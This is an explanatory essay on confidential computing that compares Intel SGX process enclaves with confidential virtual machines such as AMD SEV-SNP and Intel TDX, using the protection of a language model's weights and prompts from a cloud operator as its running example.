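# Process-level enclaves and confidential virtual machines: two ways to isolate a workload from its host

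## What both designs protect, and from whom

Confidential computing uses processor hardware to protect data while a program is working on it. Disk encryption protects stored data, and protocols such as TLS protect data crossing a network. But a program has to hold its data in readable form to compute, and on an ordinary rented server, whoever administers the machine can read it there. Processor makers have built two kinds of protection against this. A process-level enclave is a protected region inside a single running program. The main example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which first shipped in 2015. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, whose memory and processor state the administrator cannot read. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. Enclaves and CVMs are both called trusted execution environments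 (TEEs).

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and serves it to customers with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a server it rents. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 14 GB of memory. The company wants to keep the server's operator from seeing the weights, which were expensive to produce, and the prompts its users send.

### Why the operator can normally read everything

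The company's program runs on top of a stack of other software. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, count four privilege levels on a typical cloud server. PyTorch and the serving script have the least privilege. The next level down is the kernel of the operating system in the company's virtual machine; that operating system and its programs together make up the guest. The hypervisor, the operator's software that creates and schedules virtual machines, runs beneath the guest. The machine's firmware is at the lowest level, and part of it runs in a processor mode with more power than the hypervisor has. Software at each level can freely read and change whatever runs at the less privileged levels, so a program has to trust everything underneath it, down to the processor.

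In the ordinary design, a hypervisor can read a guest's memory because it controls how the guest's addresses map to the memory chips. PyTorch refers to a weight by a virtual address. The processor translates that into a "guest-physical" address using tables that the guest kernel maintains, then translates the result into a location in the memory chips using tables that the hypervisor maintains. The hypervisor can point one of its own addresses at the same location and read the weight. It can also read the guest's registers, because the processor saves them in a structure accessible to the hypervisor whenever the guest hands over control.

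None of this requires an exploit. On servers that use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, an administrator can run `virsh dump`, a troubleshooting command that writes a guest's core to a file, according to Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core*. A running guest pauses during the dump and then resumes, according to IBM's *The virsh dump command*. Running the command on the company's virtual machine would give the operator a file containing the model's weights and any prompts in memory at that moment.

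### The attacker

Both designs assume that the attacker controls the host's software, from the firmware up to the hypervisor. The attacker may be the operator, a rogue employee, or an intruder with the operator's powers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what such an attacker can do to an ordinary guest: read and write any memory on the host, edit the hypervisor's translation tables, choose which physical pages hold the guest's data, inject interrupts, pause, copy or migrate the guest, and control the disks and network cards it uses.

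These assumptions do not imply that cloud providers have bad intent. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao leave the host out of the trusted software because there is so much of it to attack. They also point out that the host normally loads the guest's firmware, kernel and start-up settings, so the guest's owner cannot rely on any of these before checking them. AMD (2020) describes its first two generations of encrypted virtual machines as built for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", but for the later SEV-SNP it assumes a malicious one.

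ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. Ordinary virtual machines should already protect against the other tenant, though a CVM adds a second layer. Confidential computing is designed to stop the administrator. Hardware vendors exclude the physical attacker and the compromised manufacturer from the protection they promise.

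### Memory encryption

Suppose a user's prompt contains a medical question. While the processor is working on it, the text is readable in registers and caches. When the text moves to the memory chips, an encryption engine encrypts it with a key that no host software can obtain, then decrypts it when the program needs it again. If the operator's hypervisor reads that memory on an AMD machine, it gets ciphertext. SGX differs in that it also blocks reads from outside the enclave.

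Server processors now mostly use a form of encryption that depends on the key $K$, the physical address $a$ and the data $P$, and on nothing else:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same text encrypts differently in two places and an attacker cannot usefully move encrypted blocks around. But the encryption is also deterministic. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext, and someone who can watch the ciphertext learns that the value has recurred. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a step back from the SGX hardware in older personal computers, one that Intel accepted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A model with 14 GB of weights needs the larger capacity.

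Encryption also doesn't prevent an attacker who controls the translation tables from restoring an old encrypted copy of a page or substituting a different page, because neither requires decrypting anything. Both designs therefore add hardware checks on which enclave or guest owns each page of memory.

### Measurement and attestation

Because the untrusted host loads the code, the company still needs to know that its own code is running in the protected environment. As the host loads the code, trusted hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the initial code and settings. Suppose the operator adds a line to the serving script that saves every prompt to a log. The altered script can still start, but if it is part of the measured image, the hash will not match the one the company calculated from the original.

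A matching hash shows which code started, but not whether that code is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues note that an image with a backdoor in it still has a valid measurement. The hash also does not cover pages that the environment adds after start-up, so the measured code has to check whatever it loads next, for instance by verifying a signature. That includes 14 GB of weights arriving from a disk that the operator controls.

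Attestation is how the measurement reaches someone at a distance in a form they can believe. Costan and Devadas describe it as a key exchange with a signature attached. In the example, it would go like this:

1. The company's key server picks a fresh secret number $A$ and sends $g^A$, the opening half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a key over a line that others can read.
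2. Software in the protected environment picks its own secret $B$. It returns $g^B$ together with a signature over $(g^A, g^B, M)$, where $M$ is the measurement. Trusted hardware holds the signing key, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
3. The key server checks the certificate and the signature, and compares $M$ with the hash it expects.
4. Both sides compute the shared key $g^{AB}$, and the key server uses it to send the key that decrypts the weights.

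The operator relays all of these messages but cannot substitute its own key half, because the signature covers both halves. Nor can it replay an old exchange, because $g^A$ is new each time. The host can read the program image before it starts, including any secrets stored there, so ANSSI wants secrets released only after the checks succeed. The same mechanism can protect prompts. The environment includes a session key in its attestation report, and a user who verifies the report can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the boundary.

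### What the designs leave out

Neither design guarantees that the service keeps running. The operator can stop scheduling the company's virtual machine, deny it memory or switch off the server, and no processor feature can prevent that. A customer who needs guaranteed uptime has to get it from spare servers and contracts.

Protection is less clear against side channels, which leak information through a computation's behavior, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives a simplified example from elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a program processes a secret number bit by bit. For a 0 it performs a doubling, and for a 1 a doubling followed by an addition. Someone who can tell the two operations apart from the processor's power use can read the secret, even though the program's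 memory stays encrypted. The programmer can fix this by adding a dummy addition for every 0. AMD likewise leaves developers of sensitive code to defend against many such attacks, and does not prevent a host from identifying the running software by its memory access patterns. Vendors have closed some channels in hardware. For example, newer AMD processors can hide a guest's ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops attackers who have only software from exploiting the repeated-value leak.

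Industry documents differ on which physical attacks confidential computing should address. Memory encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include the chip makers, also includes attacks that monitor the memory bus. AMD and Intel do not, and this difference has become a serious problem for anyone who relied on the Consortium's broader definition.

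Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. On Intel servers, they recorded the ciphertexts of a lookup table that the attestation code uses when signing, then matched ciphertexts on the bus against this record to see which table entry each step used. This let them recover a secret attestation key and sign false SGX and TDX reports. In one demonstration, they ran a language-model front end with no protection, and it still passed attestation, including Nvidia's check on the GPU. They also extracted signing keys from a guest on AMD's newest SEV-SNP processors, where ciphertext hiding does not protect against someone reading the bus directly. Researchers at KU Leuven built a different attack, Battering RAM, around a module costing less than 50 euros. *TEE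 Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic encryption, which vendors can change only in new hardware.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to mitigate them. An operator willing to open the case could therefore forge a report, collect the language-model company's decryption key and copy the weights. A guarded data centre makes that harder, but a remote user cannot tell whether the machine is in one, because attestation does not identify who runs it, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out. ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing at all when the provider may be actively hostile, because of the record of both software and physical attacks. That seems right for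 a determined operator, but confidential computing still gives substantial protection against an administrator snooping from a keyboard or an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor.

### Two places to draw the line

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A CVM's TCB excludes the hypervisor, so a flaw there should not expose the prompts, but it includes the guest kernel, where a flaw can. Flaws in the processor's hardware and firmware are the most serious. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root seed behind the attestation signing key on AMD's "Milan" server processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Anyone who has that seed can forge attestation reports for the chip, however well the customer's own code is written.

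Both designs put the processor in the TCB and the operator's software outside it. They differ over the guest's operating system:

| Layer | In the example | Enclave | CVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | PyTorch, serving script, weights, prompts | Inside, in whole or part | Inside |
| Guest operating system | Linux kernel, drivers, system services | Outside | Inside |
| Hypervisor and host firmware | The operator's software | Outside | Outside |
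| Devices | Disks, network cards, GPUs | Outside | Outside by default |
| Processor and its firmware | Made by Intel, AMD or Arm | Trusted | Trusted |

The second row accounts for a lot of code. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidential VMs Explained* that a full guest operating system typically brings the TCB of a CVM to millions of lines, but it also lets PyTorch run unmodified. An enclave leaves out the guest operating system, so something inside the enclave has to provide the operating system services that PyTorch expects.

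People who build these systems take three positions on where the line should go:

- Isolate the process, so that the company trusts only its own program and the processor.
- Isolate the virtual machine, so that existing software runs as it is and the company accepts the guest operating system as part of what it trusts.
- Isolate the virtual machine and divide it inside, so that the hardware also shields the most sensitive code from the rest of the guest.

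## The case for isolating a single process: Intel SGX

SGX suits a small program that holds something valuable. One example is the language-model company's key server, which checks attestation reports and hands out the key that decrypts the weights. Suppose the company runs this server on a rented machine too. The program might be a few thousand lines long, and an operator who read its memory could decrypt all 14 GB of weights.

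*Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, by McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, described Intel's design for process-level enclaves in 2013. The design adds 17 instructions and a new processor mode. An enclave occupies a range of addresses inside an ordinary process. The operating system still allocates the enclave's memory and schedules its threads, but it can't read or alter what is inside.

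### The enclave page cache

At boot, the firmware reserves a range of physical memory. If a device such as a network card or GPU tries to access that range, the processor behaves as if the memory did not exist. Most of the range forms the enclave page cache (EPC), a pool of 4 KB pages that all the enclaves on the machine share.

The processor keeps an entry for every EPC page in a table called the enclave page cache map. The entry records whether the page is in use, what type it is, which enclave owns it, which virtual address the enclave may use for it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. Only SGX instructions can change the table.

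SGX records each page's virtual address because the operating system still controls the page tables. Suppose the key server has one routine that refuses a request and another that releases the key, each on its own page. A hostile operating system could swap the two mappings and make the program release the key when it should refuse, without reading any protected memory. SGX blocks the swap because the pages' new addresses don't match the recorded ones.

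### Building an enclave

The untrusted operating system builds the enclave, and the processor keeps a log of what it does:

1. `ECREATE` turns a free EPC page into the enclave's control structure. The operating system supplies the address range and settings, including whether a debugger may look inside.
2. `EADD` copies 4 KB of code or data into another free page and fills in its ownership entry. The processor logs the page's position, type and permissions, but not yet its contents.
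3. `EEXTEND` adds 256 bytes of the contents to the log, so a full page takes 16 calls. A 1 MB program needs 256 calls to `EADD` and 4,096 to `EEXTEND`.
4. `EINIT` closes the log and, if its checks pass, allows programs to enter the enclave.

The processor stores only a SHA-256 hash of the log, and this hash is the enclave's measurement. The measurement changes if the code changes, if the operating system puts two pages at the same address, or if it skips measuring a page.

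`EINIT` compares that hash with the one in the developer's signed certificate, and also checks the signature and the enclave's settings. *Overview of an Intel Software Guard Extensions Enclave Life Cycle* (Intel, 2016) lists a further input, a launch token that the processor's launch key authenticates. These checks don't prove that the enclave is the right one. The certificate carries its own public key, so an attacker can write a different enclave and sign it with a different key. The company can detect the substitution only by checking the enclave's identity remotely.

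### Entry, exit and interruption

A program enters the enclave with `EENTER`, specifying a thread control structure. This structure is an enclave page that fixes where the thread starts. The processor checks that no other thread is using the structure, clears cached address translations for the enclave, switches to enclave mode and jumps to the fixed address. Without a fixed entry point, a caller could jump past the attestation check to the code that releases the key.

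In enclave mode, the processor allows access to an EPC page only if the running enclave owns the page and accesses it through the recorded virtual address. Software outside the enclave that tries to read the page gets the same response as if the memory didn't exist. The enclave can read and write ordinary memory, which is how it exchanges data with the rest of the program, but it can't execute code there.

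The enclave calls `EEXIT` to leave. The processor clears the cached translations again, frees the thread structure and jumps to an address outside the enclave. It does not clear the registers, so the operating system can read any key the enclave's code leaves in them.

Interrupts need different treatment because they can arrive at any moment, including when a key is in a register. In an asynchronous exit, the processor saves the registers inside the enclave, replaces their contents with harmless values and only then calls the operating system's handler. Afterwards, a short routine outside the enclave runs `ERESUME`, which restores the saved registers. The processor still reports the type of exception to the operating system and, for a page fault, which page the enclave was using.

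The operating system can also move enclave pages to ordinary memory when the EPC fills up. `EBLOCK` prevents new translations to a page, and `ETRACK` lets the processor detect when every core that was running the enclave has left it and so no longer holds an old translation. `EWB` then encrypts the page, gives it a new version number, which stays in the EPC, and computes an authentication code over the contents, the ownership data and the version.

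When `ELDU` or `ELDB` loads the page back, the processor checks the authentication code against that version and then erases the version. The operating system therefore can't restore an older copy of the page, such as one from before the company revoked a customer's access. `EREMOVE` frees the pages at the end of the enclave's life.

### Identities, reports and quotes

Each enclave has two identities, held in registers that *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) calls MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER. MRENCLAVE holds the hash of the build log. MRSIGNER holds a hash of the public key that verifies the developer's certificate, so every enclave from one developer can share it.

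The choice between MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER matters when an enclave stores data on disk. The enclave calls `EGETKEY` to get a key that depends on the processor and on one of these identities. If the key server encrypts its records with a key tied to MRENCLAVE, only that exact build can read them, so a security update locks the company out of its data. If the key is tied to MRSIGNER, later versions can read the records, but so can any code that the holder of the signing key releases as a later version of the same product. Security version numbers prevent an older, vulnerable release from opening data that a newer one has stored.

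An enclave proves its identity to another enclave on the same machine with `EREPORT`. The processor produces a report containing the enclave's two identities, its settings and 256 bits of its choosing, and adds a message authentication code. The key for this code is available only to the `EREPORT` instruction and the receiving enclave. The receiver gets the key through `EGETKEY` and recomputes the code. If the two codes match, the report came from the same processor.

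A remote customer can't obtain that key, so for remote attestation the enclave sends its report to the Quoting Enclave, a special enclave with access to a signing key. The Quoting Enclave checks the report and replaces its authentication code with a signature, producing a quote. The enclave uses the 256 free bits to tie its fresh public key to the quote.

In the first version, the signature showed only that one of a large group of genuine processors had made it, which protected the owner's privacy. On later servers, Intel certifies a key for each platform, and cloud operators can download the certificates in advance and verify quotes without contacting Intel each time.

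### Memory added after start-up

The original design fixed an enclave's pages at `EINIT`. That was acceptable for a key server but not for ordinary software, which allocates memory as it runs. Baumann, Peinado and Hunt (2014), in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, ran into this problem when they tried to run unmodified Windows programs, including Microsoft's SQL Server database, in enclaves. They worked on an Intel emulator because no SGX processor existed yet.

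The second revision of SGX lets the operating system add a page to an enclave with `EAUG`, but the enclave can't use the page until it runs `EACCEPT`. Otherwise, the operating system could place memory at an address that the program treats as empty. `EACCEPTCOPY` accepts a page and fills it from elsewhere in the enclave, so a program can load its libraries only when it uses them. In Haven, starting the PowerShell command line loaded 124 MB of libraries, but the program accessed only 4% of those pages before showing a prompt.

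Adding pages this way does not change MRENCLAVE. Baumann and colleagues consider this safe because the measured code controls what goes into the new pages.

### The integrity tree and its removal

The first SGX processors protected enclave memory against someone tampering with the memory chips as well as against software. Each 64-byte line had a counter $v$, which the memory encryption engine increased at every write. The engine used the counter in encrypting the line, and stored an authentication code beside the ciphertext $C$ at address $a$:

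$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, v, C)$$

Writing the same value twice therefore gave different ciphertexts. If an attacker put back an old $C$ and its old $T$, the check would fail because $v$ had since changed.

But there were too many counters to keep inside the processor, so most of them were in ordinary memory too, and the attacker could try to restore an old counter along with the old data. The engine prevented this with a tree. It protected each group of eight counters with a counter one level up, and repeated this at each level until the remaining counters fitted inside the processor. To restore an old line of data, the attacker would then also have had to restore a counter inside the processor, which they could not reach. *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) describes the tree as reflecting the state of the whole protected area at a given time, which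 rules out both modification and replay.

With $r$ counters inside the processor and $d$ levels of counters in memory, the tree can protect

$$S = 64 \cdot r \cdot 8^{d} \text{ bytes}$$

$S$ grows in proportion to the counter storage on the chip. Adding a level to the tree multiplies $S$ by eight, but it also adds a memory access whenever the counters are not in cache. Intel gives the EPC limit as 256 MB on an earlier server generation and 512 GB per socket on third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, which is 2,048 times as much. Reaching the higher limit with the tree would have taken four more levels, or 2,048 times as much counter storage on the chip.

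*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel stopped using the tree. SGX's designers had expected programs to use small amounts of protected memory, but developers started putting whole applications into enclaves. At that scale, fetching the tree's levels used up memory bandwidth and slowed programs down, and the tree took up a lot of memory. Removing it left only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

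The tree had also stopped aliasing attacks, in which software configures two addresses to reach the same physical memory and uses one to bypass the ownership checks, so Intel had to add another defense. It uses a spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory to mark each line that an enclave has written. Outside software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that outside software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Hardware can't detect two aliases that both lie inside the EPC, so trusted firmware checks for them at boot.

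The same redesign let an enclave run on servers with several processors. The processors agree on shared keys and encrypt enclave data sent between them. This link is protected against tampering and replay, but memory no longer is.

*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes an optional mode that restores part of the lost protection. It stores a short authentication code with each line of memory, in space that error correction would otherwise use. The code isn't tied to a counter, so an old line with its old code still passes the check.

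| Attack on enclave memory | Early SGX, with tree | Server SGX from 2021 | Server SGX with optional integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays it | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads it | Protected | Partly: only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Partly: same limit |
| Physical attacker alters it | Detected | Not detected | Partly detected |
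| Physical attacker replays old contents | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Battering RAM exploits this loss with a cheap interposer on the memory bus. The interposer creates an alias after the boot-time checks have finished, giving the attacker read and write access to enclave memory. Intel responded that the optional mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, can provide additional protection against such attacks. Intel treats Battering RAM as out of scope, as it does TEE.fail, and points to the limits stated in the 2021 paper.

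The trade is worth making for the company's model, because its 14 GB of weights cannot fit in 256 MB of protected memory. The key server benefits much less. Its few thousand lines of code do not need 512 GB of protected memory, and on a newer server it loses its defence against replay on the memory bus.

### The argument for trusting as little as possible

SGX's designers wanted a service provider to be able to send secrets to a remote machine while placing its trust "only in the enclave application", as McKeen and colleagues put it. Anati and colleagues say the provider must also trust the processor's hardware and firmware.

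Any code with access to a secret can expose it through a mistake, and an operating system kernel or a hypervisor contains a great deal of code. With an enclave, the company no longer has to trust either one, or the administrators who control them. For the key server, the software it still has to trust is a program short enough for its engineers to read in full. If they build the program and compute the hash themselves, a matching measurement shows that the enclave is running the code they reviewed.

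McKeen and colleagues contrasted SGX with whole-VM protection at the outset. They objected that HyperWall, an earlier research design that protected entire virtual machines, left an operating system inside the trust boundary of every application.

Baumann and colleagues argued that the customer of an ordinary cloud has to trust the provider's software and administrators, the cleaners and security guards who can get to the hardware, and the police and courts of any country where the provider might copy the data. They designed Haven to give the customer roughly the security of a private server in a locked cage, with the provider supplying only processor time, storage and a network.

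They also considered and rejected a small trusted hypervisor that the customer could check by its hash. The provider has to be able to patch its hypervisor, and anyone who can install a patch can also install a backdoor. Unless the hypervisor has a machine-checked proof of its isolation, the customer has to trust the provider again.

### How well the argument holds

Every line of trusted code may contain a fault, but software faults are only part of the risk. The Foreshadow attack, published in 2018, used the processor's speculative execution to read enclave secrets, and it would have worked even if the enclave's code were flawless. It did not modify the hardware. Baumann and colleagues may therefore have been right when they argued earlier that attackers find hardware extremely hard to modify and that manufacturers validate it heavily, but neither prevented the attack. Keeping a program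 short reduces the risk of faults in its code, but not of faults in the processor.

An enclave removes the kernel from the trusted set only in the sense that the kernel can't read the enclave's memory. The enclave still depends on the kernel for files, network traffic and the time of day, and a hostile kernel can return false results. For example, when the enclave requests new memory, the kernel might return the address of a buffer that already holds the key. Researchers call these Iago attacks, and defending against them takes more code inside the enclave. Haven's checking layer, which also contains its own file system and thread scheduler, came to 23,095 lines, several times the size of the key server it might protect.

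SGX shuts out an administrator who has only software access. The Haven paper, written when SGX still had the integrity tree, also counted an employee with access to the hardware among the threats it addressed. On current servers, that part of its claim no longer holds against someone who can attach a device to the memory bus.

Customers must also trust Intel, both to design the chip and to protect the keys used for attestation. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel keeps a copy of the root key from which each processor derives its attestation identity. Servers with several processors generate a new root key in the field and disclose it to a registration service. Anyone who stole those keys could pass off an ordinary machine as a genuine SGX server. The phrase "only the enclave application" therefore leaves out Intel, whose internal security customers cannot inspect.

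The key server's measurement is meaningful because the program is small, but measurements are much less useful for large software. Haven runs Windows programs by placing them in the enclave with a library operating system, a layer that supplies the functions of Windows. That layer has millions of lines of code and its files take up 209 MB, though any one program loads much less. No customer is going to review it, so a matching hash is little evidence that the software is safe.

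Large software also changes often, and each patch produces a new MRENCLAVE. To avoid updating the expected hash each time, a customer can accept any enclave with the right MRSIGNER, but must then trust whoever holds the signing key.

Baumann and colleagues concede that Haven's trusted computing base is "substantial", but say they were not trying to minimise it. They point out that the customer controls all the code in it, and so can scan, inspect and update that code without asking the provider. This is a good reply to someone worried about the provider, but it gives up the argument that an enclave is safer because it contains less code. The owner of a confidential virtual machine has similar control, since they choose and update the guest kernel. Once PyTorch and a library operating system are inside the enclave, its remaining advantage over a virtual machine depends on how much smaller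 that bundle is than a full guest, and on how well it withstands a hostile host.

The 2014 Haven paper said that hardware able to isolate full virtual machines would be desirable for many uses, including the cloud, because it would run complete guest operating systems. It predicted that such a guest would still need something like Haven's checking layer, since a hypervisor can return false results to a guest kernel much as a kernel can to a program.

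## The case for isolating the whole virtual machine: SEV-SNP, TDX and Arm CCA

In 2014, Baumann and colleagues wrote that they would like hardware that could isolate a complete guest virtual machine, which no x86 server could then do. AMD announced the first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm with the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). All three isolate the whole virtual machine, so the language-model company can run PyTorch, its serving script and an entire Linux system inside it.

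### Why the virtual machine

*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, a Communications of the ACM article about AMD's technology, compares the cloud customer to a tenant who does not expect the landlord to put cameras in the bedroom. Public clouds rent out virtual machines, so most customers already have their software packaged as one. A web server that runs in a cloud virtual machine today can move into a protected one without being recompiled, which the industry calls "lift-and-shift". Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021), in *AMD Memory Encryption*, likewise say that applications need no changes to run under SEV.

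This works because the guest kernel is inside the boundary. PyTorch makes system calls whenever it opens a file of weights, allocates memory or starts a thread. An enclave needs a layer between those calls and an untrusted kernel. In a CVM, the company's own kernel answers them, allocating memory and scheduling threads as it would on any server. The host is involved only when the guest needs something from outside, such as a disk block or a network packet. A hostile host never receives PyTorch's memory requests, so it can't answer one with the address of a buffer that holds a key.

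Misono and colleagues cite the work of adapting programs as a main reason cloud customers did not adopt enclaves more widely. CVMs still require changes to the guest kernel, but kernel developers can make them once for everybody. The kernel has to be enlightened, meaning that it detects that it is running in a CVM, selects which memory to share and checks input from the hypervisor. Intel lists Linux 6.6 and newer as supporting TDX guests, and a customer who installs such a kernel can run PyTorch unmodified.

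CVMs also let cloud providers keep some of their usual practices, such as moving running guests to another machine before repairing a server. The hypervisor normally does this by copying the guests' memory. It can't read a CVM's memory, so AMD and Intel both have trusted components encrypt the guest's state for the transfer. A small trusted guest on each machine checks that the destination meets the required security policy.

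### SEV and SEV-ES: encryption without integrity

SEV relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a microcontroller built into the server chip that runs firmware signed by AMD. When the operator starts the company's guest, the secure processor creates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controllers. The hypervisor can request that a guest start or stop, but it never has access to the key. Data inside the chip is unencrypted, so the hardware tags it with its guest's number and blocks other software from accessing it.

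The guest decides which pages to encrypt by setting a bit in its page tables, called the C-bit, that marks each page as private or shared. The guest shares the few pages it needs to communicate with the hypervisor and devices, and keeps the rest private. Each guest needs its own key, which at first limited how many could run at once. AMD lists 15 keys for its first EPYC server processors, 509 for the second generation and 1,006 for the EPYC 9004 series.

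The original SEV encrypted memory but left the guest's saved registers readable by the hypervisor, as on an ordinary server. In *Protecting VM Register State with SEV-ES*, Kaplan (2017) gives encryption keys as an example of exposed data, since programs load them into registers to use the processor's AES instructions. One such key might decrypt the company's weights. A hypervisor could also change the saved registers, for example by overwriting the instruction pointer to make the guest skip a security check.

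SEV-ES (Encrypted State) closed this gap. The processor saves and encrypts all the registers in one uninterruptible step when the guest stops. It also stores a check value where no software can reach it, and won't resume the guest if the registers have changed.

But hypervisors legitimately need to read some registers. A program uses the `CPUID` instruction to find out which features the processor supports, and the hypervisor usually supplies the answer. Under SEV-ES, the instruction instead raises an exception inside the guest. The guest kernel copies the one register that the hypervisor needs into a shared page and calls the hypervisor. The kernel can inspect the answer before passing it to the program. A single kernel handler deals with all such requests, so drivers need no changes.

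Encrypting the registers did not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory. *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) had identified this problem from AMD's published documents before any SEV processor was on sale. It describes three working attacks and shows that a hypervisor with no control over the guest's registers could still mount a replay attack, using only the translation tables and the ability to inject interrupts.

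In *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure!* (2017), Du, Ying and colleagues showed how an attacker could gain root privileges in a guest by exploiting a flaw in how the encryption depended on the physical address. They simulated the attack on a Ryzen desktop processor because they could not yet buy a server with SEV. Later EPYC processors use an encryption mode that prevents attackers from working out this dependence, according to *SEV-Step* (2023).

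Better encryption would not have stopped SEVered, an attack that Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *SEVered*, carried out on a real SEV server. Suppose the company's guest also runs a web server that returns a public status page. The attack has two stages, which *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2019) sets out:

1. The hypervisor finds the physical pages where the guest keeps the status page.
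2. It requests the status page again and again. Each time, it first edits the translation tables so that the guest's address for the status page leads to a different physical page.

The web server reads what should be its status page, the memory controller decrypts the data with the guest's own key, and the server sends the result over the network. If the new physical page holds weights, the server sends those. Tying the encryption to the physical address doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted data stays where it was. Morbitzer and colleagues used this method to extract the full contents of a guest's memory, even when the guest was under heavy load. They needed no physical access, only a guest that answered network requests.

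### SEV-SNP: a record of who owns each page

AMD designed SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) to counter attacks of this kind. Its January 2020 white paper set out the basic rule that a guest reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

The hypervisor still maintains the tables that translate guest-physical addresses into physical ones. The processor checks their translations against a reverse map table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page. The entry for a private page records which guest owns the page and the guest-physical address where it belongs. The company's 14 GB of weights fill about 3.4 million pages, whose entries take up about 55 MB.

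The processor checks this table on every write to memory, including writes by the hypervisor and devices, and blocks any that do not come from the page's owner. It also checks a guest's reads from its own private memory. It does not check the hypervisor's reads, because the hypervisor would see only ciphertext. Software could still watch that ciphertext for repeated values, so AMD later had to add ciphertext hiding.

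To give a guest a new page, the hypervisor runs the `RMPUPDATE` instruction, which assigns the page to the guest at a particular address and clears a "validated" bit in the page's entry. The guest can't use the page as private memory until it runs `PVALIDATE` to set the bit.

Both steps are necessary. Let $r(s)$ be the guest-physical address recorded for physical page $s$. The table has room for only one address per physical page, so the hypervisor can't make one physical page appear at two guest addresses. It could still try to prepare two physical pages for the same guest address and switch between them. The guest prevents this by never validating an address twice, which means that for any two of its validated pages

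$$r(s) = r(s') \implies s = s'$$

The hardware relies on the guest kernel to help ensure that every guest address maps to exactly one physical page. The kernel has to either keep a record of the addresses it has validated or validate all of its memory at boot and none afterwards. If it validated the same address twice, the hypervisor could supply an old version of its data.

At launch, the hypervisor gives the secure processor an initial image, usually the guest's firmware. The secure processor hashes the contents of each page together with its guest address and type, so the resulting measurement also covers the layout of memory. The Linux kernel normally loads later, so this measurement would not cover it. To include it, the host can put hashes of the kernel, its initial file system and its boot settings into the initial image. If the host supplies the wrong hashes, the measurement will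 not match the expected value.

A guest under the first two versions of SEV could get an attestation only at launch, while an SEV-SNP guest can request a signed report at any time. The secure processor derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and its firmware versions, so old firmware can't sign a report with a newer version's key. This protection fails if an attacker extracts that secret, as researchers did on AMD's Milan processors.

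### TDX: a software module between hypervisor and guest

Intel put its trusted layer on the main processor cores. TDX adds a processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), which runs the TDX module, a program signed by Intel. The protected guest, which Intel calls a trust domain, runs in a less privileged part of the same mode. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time the guest gets, but it has to call the module with the `SEAMCALL` instruction to allocate them. The module checks each request before acting on it.

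The operator's machine loads the TDX module, so the processor must verify that the module is genuine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes a chain of two loaders. The first, which Intel signs, runs in memory inside the processor and verifies the second. The second checks the module's signature, hash and security version, then places the module in a reserved range of memory that other software can't access. The second loader can also install updates, so Intel can fix or extend the module without changing the processor.

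When a guest stops running, control passes to the TDX module before the hypervisor. The module keeps the guest's registers in encrypted memory. If the module can't handle an event, it raises an exception in the guest, whose kernel then determines what information to pass to the hypervisor, much as under SEV-ES.

Each guest has its own memory key, which the processor generates at the module's request. The upper bits of a physical address contain a number that selects the key. On a server with six-bit key numbers, for example, the firmware might leave 0 to 3 for ordinary use and reserve 4 to 63 for TDX. The processor raises an exception if software outside SEAM mode tries to use a reserved number.

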